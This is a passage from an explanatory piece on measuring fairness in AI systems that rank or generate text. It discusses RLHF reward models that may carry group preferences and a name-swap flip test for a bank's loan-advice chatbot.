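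### Beyond yes-or-no decisions

Most fairness metrics in these studies count favourable outcomes, such as loans. Many systems have no such outcome to count. For example, a food-donation service ranks recipients, and a chatbot writes text. Methods that combine people's judgements of particular outputs are easier to extend to these systems than methods that combine their choices of metric. *WeBuildAI* worked with rankings from the start.

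For chatbots, the closest equivalent is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question, a "reward model" learns to predict which one they prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *The Right to AI* lists this as a way for stakeholders to influence a model. Lerner and colleagues point out that if the reward model mainly reflects the preferences of certain groups, the chatbot probably will too. Their experiments only covered models that predict judgements, so they didn't measure this effect.

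People's choices of metric can still be useful when a chatbot performs a narrow task. Suppose a bank's chatbot advises customers on whether to apply for a loan. The bank could run a flip test by writing 200 enquiries, sending each one once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and counting how often the advice changes from "apply" to "don't apply". Customers could set a threshold for that count. The test would miss a chatbot that encourages everyone to apply but explains the terms more carefully to men. People would have to read the answers to catch that, and say which differences matter.
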